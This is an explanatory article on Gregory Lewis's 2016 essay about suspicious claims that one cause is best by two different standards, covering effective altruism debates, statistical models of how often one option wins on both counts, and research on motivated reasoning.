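# Beware surprising and suspicious convergence: Gregory Lewis's test for claims that one cause is best on every count

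## What the essay says

Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) describes a pattern in arguments about how to do good. Someone favours a cause for one reason, encounters a very different standard for choosing causes, and concludes that the same cause is also best by that standard. Lewis argues that this conclusion is seldom true and that attachment to the cause often explains it better than the evidence does.

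The essay comes out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Much of that work is cause prioritization, which means comparing whole problems, such as poverty, animal suffering and the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, to decide where effort does the most good. One standing disagreement is about how much priority to give the long-term future. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, and its strong form holds that this is the most important feature of our actions. Neartermism is the label used on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, for setting priorities by effects on beings alive now or soon. Some of the arguments Lewis distrusts most try to argue from one outlook to the other by appealing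 to flow-through effects, the indirect later consequences of an action, such as the economic growth that follows from better health.

### The opera

Lewis begins with an invented conversation. Oliver concludes that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she is mainly interested in improving human welfare. Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

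Lewis brings two charges against this answer, and they need separate handling.

The claim is surprising even if the arts and human welfare are not at odds, because what is best for one purpose is usually not best for another. Lewis uses "convergence" to mean agreement between two standards about how good the options are. He thinks that most standards people care about agree to some extent, so that what does well on one tends to do fairly well on the other, and he calls this weak convergence. It gives Eleanor a reason to expect the opera to do some good for welfare, but very little reason to expect a double win, in which one option is the very best on both standards. For that, the opera would have to improve welfare more than every other use of the money in the world, even though nobody chose it for that purpose.

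The claim is also suspicious, because Oliver is an opera enthusiast. Lewis suspects motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Eleanor can explain Oliver's claim in two ways. He may have looked impartially for the best way to improve human welfare and found that it was the opera, or he may have wanted reasons to keep favouring the opera and found some. Bias is the more likely explanation, because the opera is unlikely to be best on both counts and an enthusiast is likely to argue for it anyway.

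A claim can be surprising without being suspicious, and vice versa. Suppose an economist with no interest in music compared two hundred ways of raising human welfare and ranked the opera first. Everyone would be surprised, but nobody could attribute the result to a love of opera. An opera-lover who says that the opera does more for the arts than a new car park would is certainly partial and also right. Oliver is an enthusiast making an improbable claim, and the improbability gives Eleanor grounds to bring up his enthusiasm.

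### Five examples

Few effective altruists defend the opera as a leading cause, as Lewis readily says. He thinks the same error is common among them all the same, and offers five examples that he calls provocative:

1. People who chose their careers before they took up effective altruism often stay in them afterwards, and then give reasons why staying is the best option, at least for them.
2. Some people grant that the far future matters overwhelmingly and still hold that animal welfare charities are the best ones to give to. Their grounds are that the benefits are robust, that the flow-through effects are good, and that work aimed directly at the far future is speculative.
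3. Other people say the same, on the same grounds, for charities that fight global poverty.
4. Enthusiasts for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them) or for anti-ageing research want longer lives for themselves, and claim that their field is also one of the best buys for an altruist.
5. Some advocates of veganism claim that it is the best diet for animal welfare, for the environment, for individual health and for taste.

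Lewis finds the same sequence in all of these cases. A person already has a commitment when they meet a new consideration that bears considerably on it. They keep the commitment and defend it with new arguments, which Lewis calls a "rearguard action". Following the new consideration would probably have led them to a different conclusion, but they use it to support their original choice.

The animal charity case shows how the supporting arguments usually go. The donor first argues that the charity helps the far future by spreading antispeciesism, the rejection of discrimination by species, because a civilisation that has absorbed it will probably treat other creatures better. The donor then adds that it is hard to know what anyone can do today to help the far future directly. Both points may be correct, but the donor hasn't compared animal charities with the alternatives, as a claim that they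 are best requires. Lewis asks whether antispeciesism is the most important ingredient of a good future, compared with, say, not going extinct. He would put a similar question to Oliver, who may well be right that the arts are part of human welfare but still has to explain why they matter more than preventing death and disability. Lewis says he has struggled to find convincing answers to such questions, and he considers the shortage of public arguments suspicious in itself.

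The animal and poverty examples are more damaging together than either is alone. Advocates of animal charities argue that their cause is the best choice for the far future because its benefits are robust, its flow-through effects are good and the rival causes are speculative. Advocates of poverty charities give the same reasons for their own cause. At most one of these conclusions can be true, so the shared reasons can't determine which cause is best. The obvious candidate explanation for each advocate's choice is that they already favoured that cause.

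The other examples are less clear-cut. Staying in a career can have innocent explanations, and Lewis sets aside several of them (personal fit, the friction of moving, years already spent in training) before he makes the charge. A surgeon who hears about effective altruism at forty has different options from a student who hears about it at twenty. The vegan need not have met any new consideration; that example rests on the number of counts on which one diet is supposed to be best. Cryonics fits the pattern best because the private motive is obvious.

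### What Lewis does not claim

A suspicious claim can be true. Lewis says of Oliver that "he could be biased and right", and that showing his bias would not show his arguments to be unsound. The better Eleanor can establish his bias, the less weight she should give to his word and his selection of evidence.

Lewis does not think that everyone who gives to poverty charities makes this error. Some donors reject the case for the far future, for instance because they hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Others accept the case but think another consideration outweighs it. Lewis's example is a donor who is unsure which moral theory is right and chooses to fight tropical disease because nearly everyone agrees on the value of stopping it, while few agree on the value of research into AI risk. Neither donor claims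 that one choice is best by two standards, since the first uses only one standard and the second says openly which of two prevailed. Lewis recommends the same openness to people who are reluctant to accept a strange conclusion. They can say that researching wild animal suffering is the best action by the standards of effective altruism, but that they will do something else because the idea is so far from common sense. This admits that something is lost by choosing differently, whereas Oliver would have concluded that nothing was.

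Weaker claims also avoid most of the suspicion. Lewis rewrites the case for veganism as an example: a vegan diet is the best for animals, generally better for the environment and for health than diets with meat, worse on taste, and clearly superior all things considered. He finds this version much less suspect than the original and also "much more true". He would be surprised if the healthiest possible diet contained no animal products. The advocate can still recommend a vegan diet without claiming that it is best on every count. It is common for a policy to be good for two things, and the essay gives no reason to dismiss claims of that kind.

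Lewis argues that if causes converge weakly, the best project for one cause is unlikely to be the best for another but is "pretty likely" to be pretty good for it. He concludes that people who work on different causes should mostly welcome one another's work. He also sees room for moral trade, in which people with different values each do something the other values and both gain by their own standards. He expects the spillovers between causes to be uneven, since better global health probably does more to lower the risk of human extinction than work on extinction does for the poor. But he credits Carl Shulman, who read a draft, with the point that these direct spillovers are probably small compared with what the causes gain by sharing infrastructure, ideas and expertise on matters like tax and career advice.

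Two of the five examples apply to Lewis himself. He writes that he made "exactly the same sorts of suspicious arguments" for global poverty, and he is fairly confident that his decision to stay in medicine does not reflect the merits either, though it may turn out well by luck. He is unwilling to accuse particular people, but asks readers who recognise themselves in the examples to think again.

Lewis admits that none of his five examples comes from the far-future causes, or from "meta" causes such as building up the effective altruism movement. He says that he could not think of good ones, and attributes this either to his own bias or to a selection effect, since obscure causes tend to reach better-informed people. He expects that supporters of these causes would make more mistakes if the causes were less esoteric. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning with a strong interest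 in AI, soon suggested an example. Commenting on the copy of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* posted there, the reader observed that Eliezer Yudkowsky had created the site partly to persuade people that the best use of money was to fund research on safe AI, and that much of the reasoning on the site reached this conclusion wherever it started. The reader did not necessarily disagree with the conclusion, and another commenter added that a suspicious conclusion is not necessarily wrong.

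### Publication and use

Lewis posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and his own website on 24 January 2016. By 2026, readers' votes had given it 252 points on the Forum and 25 on LessWrong. It also won Lewis a $1,000 prize in a vote on the most useful writing of effective altruism's first decade; the Forum published the results in 2022. Well over a hundred later posts and comments link to *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, on topics from nuclear war to chicken welfare, the latest of them from May 2026.

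The statistical half of the argument has a forerunner in Lewis (2014), *Why the tails come apart*, which asks why the extreme cases on one measure are so rarely the extreme cases on a correlated measure. Tall men do better at basketball, yet many thousands of American men are taller than the average professional player and do not play professionally. The fastest servers in tennis are very good players but not the best ones. A closing note applies this to charity. Even when estimates of how much good charities do are quite accurate, the charity with the highest estimate is probably not the one that does the most good, though it remains the best bet because nobody knows which of the others beats it. The 2016 essay replaces "estimated good" and "actual good" with any two standards a person might care about. One LessWrong reader complained that it was therefore a special case of the earlier piece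 and that Lewis should have presented it as one. The complaint seems right about why convergence is surprising, but not about why it is suspicious, because the 2014 essay does not discuss the motives of the person making the claim.

The best-documented use of the essay comes from Hauke Hillebrandt of Let's Fund. The organisation researches pressing problems such as climate change and then crowdfunds for nonprofits that work on policy solutions, as Hillebrandt (2024) explains in *Let's Fund*. In a comment under Lewis's essay, Hillebrandt credits it with the decision to prioritise research over crowdfunding. Let's Fund had been trying to maximise both the money it moved to good causes and the research it produced, but there was no reason to expect one programme of work to be the best way to do both. Because wealth is so unequal, an organisation that cared only about moving money would seek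 very rich donors instead of crowdfunding. Hillebrandt likens Lewis's argument to the Tinbergen rule in economics, which holds that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has independent policy targets.

Hillebrandt made the same argument about public money in a paper on climate policy, which the comment quotes at length. Hillebrandt recommends keeping aid and climate budgets separate, even though rich countries sometimes fund aid projects that harm the climate, such as gas power plants, and it is natural to look for projects that cut both poverty and emissions. Some projects do cut both. In Brazil, paying extremely poor households to conserve forest reduced deforestation by 3–5%. In a randomised trial in Uganda, paying farmers to keep their forest standing prevented emissions at $0.46 per ton of carbon dioxide, compared with low estimates of $125 for the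 damage a ton does. Hillebrandt would still spend aid on whatever reduces poverty or raises growth most, which may include gas plants, since poor countries need energy and gas is much cleaner than coal. Climate money would go to whatever prevents the most warming, such as results-based payments for rainforest conservation, for which Norway has pledged Brazil up to $1 billion.

Not all the figures in that passage support its conclusion. Hillebrandt puts the average cost of preventing deforestation in Brazil, the example of climate money well spent, at $13 per ton. The Ugandan payments, the example of a project that serves two goals, cost about a twenty-eighth as much. The result of a single trial may not hold at national scale, and a low price per ton does not show that paying farmers to leave trees alone is the best way to reduce their poverty, which a double win would also require. But a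 funder who rejected the Ugandan scheme merely because it served two goals would have missed the cheaper way to reduce emissions.

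## How to estimate whether a double win is surprising

How much Oliver's claim should surprise Eleanor depends on how closely the two standards agree and on how many other options there are. Lewis pictures this as a scatterplot in which each point is an option, with its score on one standard, X, on the horizontal axis and its score on the other, Y, on the vertical axis.

With no convergence, the points show no pattern, and the winner on X is no more likely than any other option to win on Y. With strong convergence, the points lie on a rising straight line, and the same option is certain to win on both. Weak convergence covers everything in between, and the points fill a tilted ellipse. For instance, people who run fast tend to throw far, and people with a large vocabulary tend to have a good working memory. Lewis argues that moral theories converge in this way too, since Kantians and utilitarians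 start from very different principles but both condemn assault and lying and praise kindness. He suggests they agree because theories that keep conflicting with common sense don't survive.

### Why the winners differ

Weak convergence means that something besides X also affects Y. Only one option is the best on X, but many others are nearly as good, and some of those will do better on whatever else affects Y. The best option on X would have to be lucky to beat all of them on Y. For example, people with higher IQs tend to be wealthier, but the cleverest people are not the richest.

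Trade-offs can make a double win less likely among top performers. In the general population, good runners tend to be good throwers, but elite athletes train for one or the other, so among them the better runners may be worse throwers. Lewis thinks the same may happen with charities. A programme designed to do as much as possible for X probably does less for Y than it could have.

Lewis also lists three conditions that make a double win more likely. First, the field may be small. If the only alternative to the opera were punching people in the face, the opera would win on most standards. Second, the correlation may be high. It isn't surprising when the best runner over 100 metres is also the best over 200, but it would be astonishing if the same person threw the discus furthest. Third, the scores may have heavy tails, with a few options scoring enormously higher than the rest. Lewis, who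 got this last condition from the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, reasons that heavy tails stretch the ellipse towards a point and leave fewer rivals on either side of it. The first two conditions are right, but the third needs correcting.

### The chance of a double win

In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen calculates the chance that one option wins on both standards in a simple model. Each option gets two scores from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The correlation between the scores is r, which runs from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they rise together in a straight line. With two options, the chance of a double win is exactly 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 1/2 when r is 0 and 2/3 when r is 0.5. For more than two options, Gwern estimated the chance by simulation.

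| Number of options | Chance of a double win if the standards are unrelated | Chance at r = 0.25 | r needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 5% | 11% | 0.85 |

With 100 options, r has to be about 0.91 for a double win to be as likely as not. Few pairs of moral standards can agree that closely, so Lewis is right to expect different winners in a large field. But 11% is not negligible, and a claim with that prior chance needs good evidence, though the evidence need not be extraordinary.

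Anyone who applies these figures to real causes has to judge both the correlation and the number of options. Neither Lewis nor Gwern estimates the correlation between, say, what is good for the arts and what is good for welfare. The number of options is also hard to judge, because ten charities that all hand out the same mosquito nets don't amount to ten separate chances of beating the opera, and options that nobody would seriously consider hardly count. The model also leaves out trade-offs, which would further lower the chance of a double win.

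Gwern warns against reading too much into a failure to win twice. Height still matters in basketball, although the tallest player is not the best one. Even with a correlation of 0.9999, the winners will eventually differ as the field grows.

### How fast the chance falls

If scores are normally distributed and their correlation, r, is below 1, the chance of a double win falls to zero as the number of options, n, increases, but for positive r it falls more slowly than 1/n. Gwern writes that the chance "approaches 1⧸n" and that the advantage from correlation fades away, but the simulations on the same page show the advantage growing relative to 1/n. At r = 0.25, the chance is 1.2 times 1/n with two options, 1.8 times with ten and 2.2 times with twenty. The formula Gwern offers in support belongs to a different family of distributions, in which correlation only multiplies 1/n by a constant.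 For twenty options at r = 0.25, it gives 8%, against 11% in the simulation of normal scores.

The correct rate follows from work by the statisticians Ledford and Tawn on how often two scores are extreme together, which *Efficient simulation for dependent rare events with applications to extremes* (2016) summarises. For normal scores, take the chance that an option clears a high bar on one standard. The chance that it clears the same bar on both is roughly that number raised to the power 2/(1+r). In a field of n options, the winning score is roughly the one that a single option has a 1/n chance of reaching. A given option therefore reaches it on both standards with a chance of about n^(−2/(1+r)). Any of the n options might do so, and multiplying by n gives

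n^(−(1−r)/(1+r)).

For unrelated standards this is 1/n, as it should be. The exponent is −0.6 at r = 0.25, −1/3 at r = 0.5 and about −0.05 at r = 0.9.

Gnedin (1998), in *Records from a multivariate normal sample*, asked how often the latest in a series of normal draws beats all the earlier ones on every score. Hwang and Tsai (2010), in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, state the resulting formula. For two scores, multiplying it by n gives the chance of a double win, with the same power of n and a slowly changing factor, (log n)^(−r/(1+r)). The full expression predicts that going from ten options to twenty at r = 0.25 multiplies the chance by 0.63, compared with 0.62 in Gwern's simulations.

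The correction matters most when the field is large. Among a million options at r = 0.25, the chance of a double win is roughly one in 8,000, more than a hundred times 1/n. At r = 0.95, the large-sample theory gives a chance of about one in three for the same number of options, although Gwern calls a double win there near-impossible. A claim that one option wins on two closely related standards, such as deaths prevented and years of life saved, may therefore be reasonable even in a very large field.

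### Heavy tails and shared causes

Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, ask how often the heaviest rainfall at several weather stations comes on the same day. This is Lewis's problem with days in place of options and stations in place of standards. They point out that transforming the scores doesn't change the chance of a shared winner, as long as the scores stay in the same order. Suppose we replace each score y on Y with 2^y. The tail on Y becomes much heavier, with the best options far ahead of the rest, but every option keeps its rank and the same one still wins. So heavy tails in each score don't by themselves make a double win more likely.

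Heavy tails can, however, distort the correlation used in the calculation. If two sets of standard normal scores have a correlation of 0.5, replacing each score s with e^s lowers the ordinary correlation coefficient to 0.38 but doesn't change the chance of a double win. For data with heavy tails, correlating ranks or logarithms is safer.

The same option is more likely to win on both standards when the extreme scores have a shared cause. One great storm, for example, can bring extreme rain to two weather stations on the same day, even if their ordinary showers are largely unrelated. Dombry and colleagues prove that the chance of a shared winner falls to zero in a large field only if the two sets of extremes become independent, and they give formulas for cases in which they do not. Suppose that each score is the larger of two heavy-tailed components, one that both standards share and one of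 its own, and that all three components are equally strong. With many options, the winners coincide when the highest value comes from the shared component, so the chance settles at one third as more options are added. With only two options the chance is 2/3, the same as for normal scores with r = 0.5, but with a million options the normal scores give less than half of one per cent.

The shared cause has to dominate the separate ones at the extreme. *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions* (2018) examines scores that multiply a common factor by separate parts, and finds that whether the scores reach extremes together depends on how heavy the common factor's tail is relative to the tails of the parts. The scores themselves may have heavy or light tails. Cotton-Barratt's condition is therefore correct only for heavy tails that both standards inherit from the same source.

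For charities, a shared source might be low prices in poor countries, where a donation goes further by almost any standard that concerns the people there. This would explain why the same country appears near the top of several lists, but not why one charity beats all the others in that country, since they have the same advantage.

### Veganism as a class of diets

A reader of the essay objected to its last example, the claim that veganism is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. The reader pointed out that veganism covers many diets, so it could include the best diet for animals, a different one that is best for the environment and a third that tastes best. More generally, the reader thought that under weak convergence the great options for X are almost the same as the great options for Y.

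The general claim is too strong. If "great" means the top tenth, then at a correlation of 0.25 only about 19% of the great options for X are also great for Y, and at 0.5 about 32% are. But the reader is right that a large class is more likely to win than a single option. If the four standards were unrelated, all four winners would be vegan one time in 16 if half of all diets were vegan, and one time in 10,000 if a tenth were.

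Lewis accepted that the example did not follow neatly from his principles. If people compare only a handful of diets, each as a single option, it is not very surprising for one to keep winning, and if they compare classes of diets, a large class may well keep winning. He still found the claim a bit surprising, because there are many more ways to eat with animal products than without them, and because each added standard makes a win on every count more surprising. He kept his doubts about health and taste, and added that he would not have been astonished if even the diet with the lowest environmental impact included some animal products. The advocate faces a further difficulty because each person eats a particular diet, and a class that contains a different winner on each count may not contain any diet that wins on all of them.

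Another commenter recalled a better defence of veganism from a blog post. Animals evolved to survive, not to be eaten. They use much of their food for moving and thinking rather than growing flesh, so meat needs more land and water than plants and causes more emissions. Animals also suffer when people farm them because they evolved to avoid being prey. If this is right, veganism does well on several counts for one reason, which makes their agreement much less surprising. The commenter conceded that the same reason doesn't show that veganism is better for health or taste, the two counts on which Lewis doubted the claim most.

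### Climate, air pollution and the "high tier"

*EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* (2024), by the philosopher Richard Chappell, discusses how a large funder should divide its money among causes. One commenter on the post called Lewis's essay "one of the most overweighted in forum history", considering it speculative and without grounding in the real world. The commenter listed causes that seem to do well on a second standard: one of the best climate charities is among the best for air pollution, deworming seems to help education, and cultivated meat could do a great deal for the climate.

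Johannes Ackva, a climate researcher, replied that in the climate examples the benefits overlap but the best measures differ. Moving from coal to gas cuts air pollution about fifteenfold but carbon emissions only about twofold. The best measure against air pollution may be taking sulphur out of diesel, which does little for the climate. Someone developing meat substitutes would probably start with chicken to reduce animal suffering, but with beef to help the climate. Another commenter doubted that deworming was being judged by a second standard, since the expected economic gains, presumably through education, were already the main reason for rating it highly.

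Ackva added that there may be no good reason to keep the two standards apart. Someone who wants to prevent deaths could add deaths from climate change to deaths from air pollution and choose the option that prevents the most in total. That option may not be the best at preventing either kind. Gwern makes a similar point about hiring. An employer who insists on top scores on every test may reject the best all-round candidate, who didn't get the top score on any of them.

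The critic then granted that the best measure for one purpose is very unlikely to be the best for another. The critic argued instead that if good evidence shows something is the best for A, and perhaps also "high tier" for B, people should presume it is high tier, or even the best, for a related purpose C. Direct evidence about C would override this presumption, but the critic thinks no such evidence exists for work aimed at the long-term future.

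This is close to Lewis's own view that what is best for one cause is probably pretty good for another. The model shows how much correlation both views need. If "high tier" means a score that only a tenth of options reach, the winner on X from a field of twenty has about a 20% chance of being high tier on Y at r = 0.25, 35% at r = 0.5 and 56% at r = 0.75. At r = 0.25, it also has nearly a one-in-three chance of being below average on Y. A second success, on B, would strengthen the presumption, though by less if A and B largely measure the same thing. The critic's examples all involve closely related purposes, for which a high correlation is plausible, so they are weak evidence about purposes as far apart as treating worm infections today and protecting people in a thousand years.

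### When to use a proxy

Someone who wants the best option on Y, but knows only how the options score on X, should choose the winner on X. X then serves as a proxy for Y, a stand-in that is easier to measure than the real goal. Lewis says that even the opera would be Eleanor's best single guess for welfare if she knew only that it was best for the arts, though that guess would very probably be wrong.

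If scores are normally distributed, it is easy to calculate how much a donor loses by relying on a proxy. Gwern's table of expected maxima puts the best of twenty options 1.87 standard deviations above average. (The standard deviation is the usual unit of spread, and about two thirds of normal scores lie within one of it from the average.) A donor who could see every option's score on Y would expect to gain the full 1.87. A donor who chose the winner on X would expect only r times as much on Y, which is 0.47 when r = 0.25. That donor would do better by accurately measuring Y for just two options picked at random and choosing the better one, which has an expected score of 0.56.

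Heavy tails do affect the size of this loss. If each standard deviation on Y represents a threefold difference in the good done, a gap of 1.4 standard deviations means the option chosen using the proxy typically does between a fifth and a quarter as much good as the best option.

Real estimates of Y contain errors, sometimes so large that the proxy is better. Lewis's rule is to compare how well the direct estimates and the measured proxy each correlate with the true values of Y, and to use whichever has the higher correlation. For example, a proxy that correlates at 0.25 with the truth is better than a direct estimate that correlates at 0.2. But measuring the proxy also introduces error, and a correlation found among ordinary options may not hold among the most extreme ones, where trade-offs are strongest.

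Lewis notes that a direct estimate can also be combined with a proxy. If each correlates at 0.25 with the truth, and their errors are independent, the best combination correlates at about 0.34 and raises the expected score of the top-ranked option among twenty from 0.47 to 0.64. So direct estimates about the far future may still be worth making even if they are as poor as the critic believes.

A coach picking a relay team should time the runners and ignore how far they can throw. Lewis also gives the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets and has come top in searches for what most improves human welfare. Coming top in those searches is much stronger evidence of being best for welfare than the opera's success in a search for what is best for the arts.

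Also, a donor who backs animal charities for the sake of the far future, using the spread of antispeciesism as a proxy, should look for the charities that spread it most effectively. Weak convergence is a reason to expect these to differ from the charities that spare the most animals now. Yet Lewis observed that the same charities were usually recommended on both grounds.

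## How to judge whether bias explains the claim

Oliver can object that his love of opera has no bearing on what the opera does for human welfare. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Lewis agrees that a biased speaker may be right, but he doesn't think Eleanor should therefore judge Oliver's arguments on their merits alone.

Lewis compares Oliver to a Christian apologist (someone who argues for the faith) explaining to an undecided friend why reason clearly favours belief in God. Each argument may be fair in itself, but the apologist has chosen which ones to present and has probably understated the other side's case, so the friend gets a poor impression of the overall balance of arguments. Lewis advises the friend to discount the case somewhat, even if it is persuasive, though the friend may still learn from it.

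Some philosophers think even a discount is a mistake. Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* discusses one such argument, by Eyal Tal. Suppose Oliver notices that his belief is suspiciously convenient. If the evidence supports the belief, this discovery would mislead him, and if it doesn't, he should have given the belief up already, so he can ignore the discovery either way. Worsnip answers that this is good advice only for a perfect reasoner. Motivated reasoning leads people to seek out and overrate evidence for what they would like to believe, and they usually can't detect it by introspection. If Oliver looks at the evidence again, the same wishes will affect the second look, so he needs a warning that doesn't depend on his reading of the evidence. Worsnip asks only that Oliver become less confident, which may not mean abandoning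 the belief.

### The size of the discount

Some invented figures show how much the speaker can matter. The starting point is the 11% chance of a double win among twenty options at a correlation of 0.25. Suppose a careful assessor asserts a double win 80% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. A committed advocate asserts it 95% of the time when there is one and 60% when there isn't.

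In a thousand such cases, there would be 110 double wins. The careful assessor would announce 88 of them and falsely announce about 45 others, so an announcement would be right 66% of the time. The advocate would announce about 104 of the real ones but also 534 false ones, so hearing the advocate would raise the chance of a double win only from 11% to 16%.

Eleanor may not know which kind of speaker Oliver is. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely before he speaks, his claim should raise her estimate that he is an advocate from 50% to 83%, because advocates make such claims far more often. She should then put the chance that he is right at 25%. An improbable claim can therefore be evidence of bias, but the result depends on her assumption that advocates often make false claims.

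An advocate's concession is much more informative. If the advocate doesn't claim a double win, the chance of one falls to about 1.5%.

These figures apply when Eleanor has only Oliver's word to go on. If he cites a trial she can read herself, she can weigh it without relying on him, though she should still ask what he left out.

### What to check

Lewis's essay suggests several ways for Eleanor to judge whether Oliver is an advocate. One is to look at what a person changes after accepting a new consideration. Lewis expects that becoming convinced the far future matters most would change most people's minds about where to give and what work to do. If someone only acquires new reasons for what they were already doing, Lewis calls it a lack of "belief propagation", and he recommends that Eleanor watch for this in herself. Donations are a better test than careers, because redirecting next month's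 gift is much easier than retraining after becoming a surgeon.

Eleanor can also look at where the argument stopped. Defenders of poverty charities often say that work aimed directly at the far future is speculative, and stop there. Lewis points out that these charities' benefits to the far future are speculative too, even though their benefits to people alive now are not. The defender still has to show that these far-future benefits are less speculative than those of direct work, and Lewis had not seen anyone do so. He suspects motivated stopping, which means ending an inquiry once it has reached the answer one wanted.

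Even if the defender is right that the best way to help the far future is to pursue a proxy, poverty reduction is only one candidate. Someone who chose it impartially should be able to say why it beats the alternatives, such as spreading concern for animals. Lewis could find only one piece of work that compared proxies in this way. He also noticed that the people who thought poverty reduction was the best proxy had almost all been committed to poverty charities beforehand, and that the same pattern held for people who favoured animal causes.

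Another check is whether a donor's choice of projects within a cause changes when the goal changes. If a donor to animal charities adopts improving the far future as a goal and still favours all the same charities, the new goal probably had little to do with choosing them. But if researchers have evaluated only a handful of charities, the same one can easily rank first for both goals without any bias.

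Finally, Eleanor can check whether people's views depend on which idea they met first. If people who discovered opera before thinking about human welfare make Oliver's claim more often than those who did the reverse, Lewis takes this as a sign of bias in one group or the other, though the comparison doesn't show which. The order also isn't random, so people who find opera first may differ from the rest in other ways that affect their views.

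A reader of the essay suggested that a lack of surprise is another sign of bias. Anyone who had searched honestly and found that the opera maximises human welfare would be amazed and would probably say so, but Oliver mentions it as if it were to be expected.

### Insider knowledge

Oliver may reply that opera-lovers favour the opera because they know more about it. If they make his claim much more often than other people do, either bias or expertise would explain the difference.

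The philosopher Roger White goes further and argues that such a pattern adds nothing to the fact that people disagree. Worsnip replies that motivated reasoning would make opinions line up with people's interests rather than scatter at random. The pattern therefore makes bias more likely, perhaps on both sides.

To tell knowledge from bias, Lewis would check how well insiders do on related questions. If they often anticipate where the consensus will move, they probably know something that others don't. He would also look at who changes their mind. If better thinkers tend to switch from supporting the opera to supporting the Against Malaria Foundation, that counts against the opera and against the claim that its supporters have special insight.

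This second test assumes that better thinkers are more likely to follow the evidence. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a commentary on research into moral reasoning, suggests that skilled reasoners may be more prone to bias because they are better at interpreting ambiguous evidence to support the conclusion they want. It cites the project's own finding that people who understand science better are more likely to form views of risk that fit their group's values.

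Lewis also had the impression, though without much confidence, that more effective altruists moved from global poverty to the far future than the other way, and that those working on the far future were generally cleverer and better informed. The movement may not be evidence for far-future causes, because far more people have heard of global poverty, so most of those whom the far-future arguments could persuade will have supported poverty charities first. Suppose 900 people start with poverty and 100 with the far future, and a tenth of each group switches on hearing the other side. Ninety people will move towards the far future and ten away from it, even though the two cases are equally persuasive.

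Comparing the proportions of people who switch, instead of the totals, would correct for this, but not for the tendency of obscure causes to reach better-informed people, which would make their supporters look cleverer regardless of the causes' merits.

### Experiments on aligned judgments

The political scientist Robert Jervis described a pattern like Oliver's, which he called "belief overkill", in arguments over a ban on nuclear tests. Supporters of the ban believed that testing was a serious medical danger, would not lead to much better weapons and caused international tension. Opponents usually disagreed on all three points, although the health risks of testing have nothing to do with its military value.

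Jonathan Baron, in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, looked for the same thing in an experiment with invented candidates. Shortly after the 2004 US election, 171 people each compared 36 pairs of candidates. In each pair, one candidate took the conservative side on a moral issue, such as abortion, and the liberal side on another issue, such as taxes on high incomes. The other candidate held the opposite positions. Participants said which candidate they preferred and which was better on each issue. Every issue came up six times, so Baron could check whether a person's judgment of a tax policy depended on the candidate's other position.

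It did, but only slightly. A one-point difference in people's attitude to the moral issue, on a five-point scale, went with a 0.094-point difference in their verdict on the other issue. The effect in the opposite direction was 0.011 points. People reversed their usual verdict on an issue less than 6% of the time, but when they strongly favoured a candidate, 83% of the reversals helped that candidate. A quarter of participants hardly ever said that the two issues favoured different candidates, while another quarter said so in more than half of the pairs. Baron notes that many people show no belief overkill at all, so Eleanor can't assume that Oliver does. But these participants had only just read about the candidates, and years of attachment to a cause may have a larger effect.

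In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Liu and Ditto argue that when moral principle conflicts with good consequences, people often resolve the conflict by changing their beliefs about the consequences. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe the supporting studies in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. In one, more than 1,500 people judged whether policies on capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching teenagers about condoms were right or wrong regardless of their results, and then estimated the costs and benefits. On all four topics, the more immoral people thought a policy was, the fewer benefits and the more costs they expected from it.

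That correlation may not reflect bias, since people may condemn a policy because they think it does harm. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment is either inherently right or inherently wrong. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful executions or any other consequence. Participants who read that it was wrong still became more inclined to believe that it fails to prevent crime and kills innocent people, and those who read the opposite essay moved the other way. Lewis suspects Oliver of something similar. The tendency was somewhat stronger among conservatives, as the Cultural Cognition Project notes, but it was significant among liberals too.

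Even thinking about one's values can change one's factual beliefs. *Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2025) surveyed 1,863 Americans about six subjects, including animal welfare and migration. One group gave only their factual beliefs, while another first said how far they agreed with related value statements. The two groups' average beliefs were almost identical, but in the second group people on the left and right had moved closer to the usual beliefs of their own side. Beliefs did not shift when people knew they were about to be asked for a donation, which gave them a financial reason to think the cause less deserving. Eleanor should therefore not be too reassured if Oliver has no money at stake.

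Levy (2020), in *Suspiciously convenient belief*, concludes from such evidence that people should be less confident in their factual assessments when these neatly support their moral judgments. Oliver can value the opera as much as before, but he should be less sure of its effect on welfare.

### Incentives within effective altruism

A researcher at Rethink Priorities, an effective altruism research organisation, argued on the Forum that the movement is especially vulnerable to motivated reasoning because its members often have strong ideological reasons to expect a particular answer and seldom get quick or clear feedback when they are wrong. Most of the people who make the best-known arguments for working at the movement's organisations already work at them. They may be honest, but people who were unconvinced are less likely to have taken the jobs, and so less likely to be heard.

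The researcher quoted a consultant who had assessed a new medical device for its maker. Years later, the consultant reread the published analysis and found that nearly every choice had slightly favoured the device. Each choice was reasonable, so the journal's reviewers had not noticed any bias, and the consultant had felt objective while making them.

Motivated mistakes should favour the conclusion that the organisation wants, while honest ones should err in both directions. The researcher gave several examples of mistakes that favoured the organisation. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, said it had changed certain people's careers, but when an outside researcher questioned them, some gave the group much less credit than it had claimed. A reviewer of a charity that prepares for global food disasters also estimated its cost-effectiveness to be lower than the charity had.

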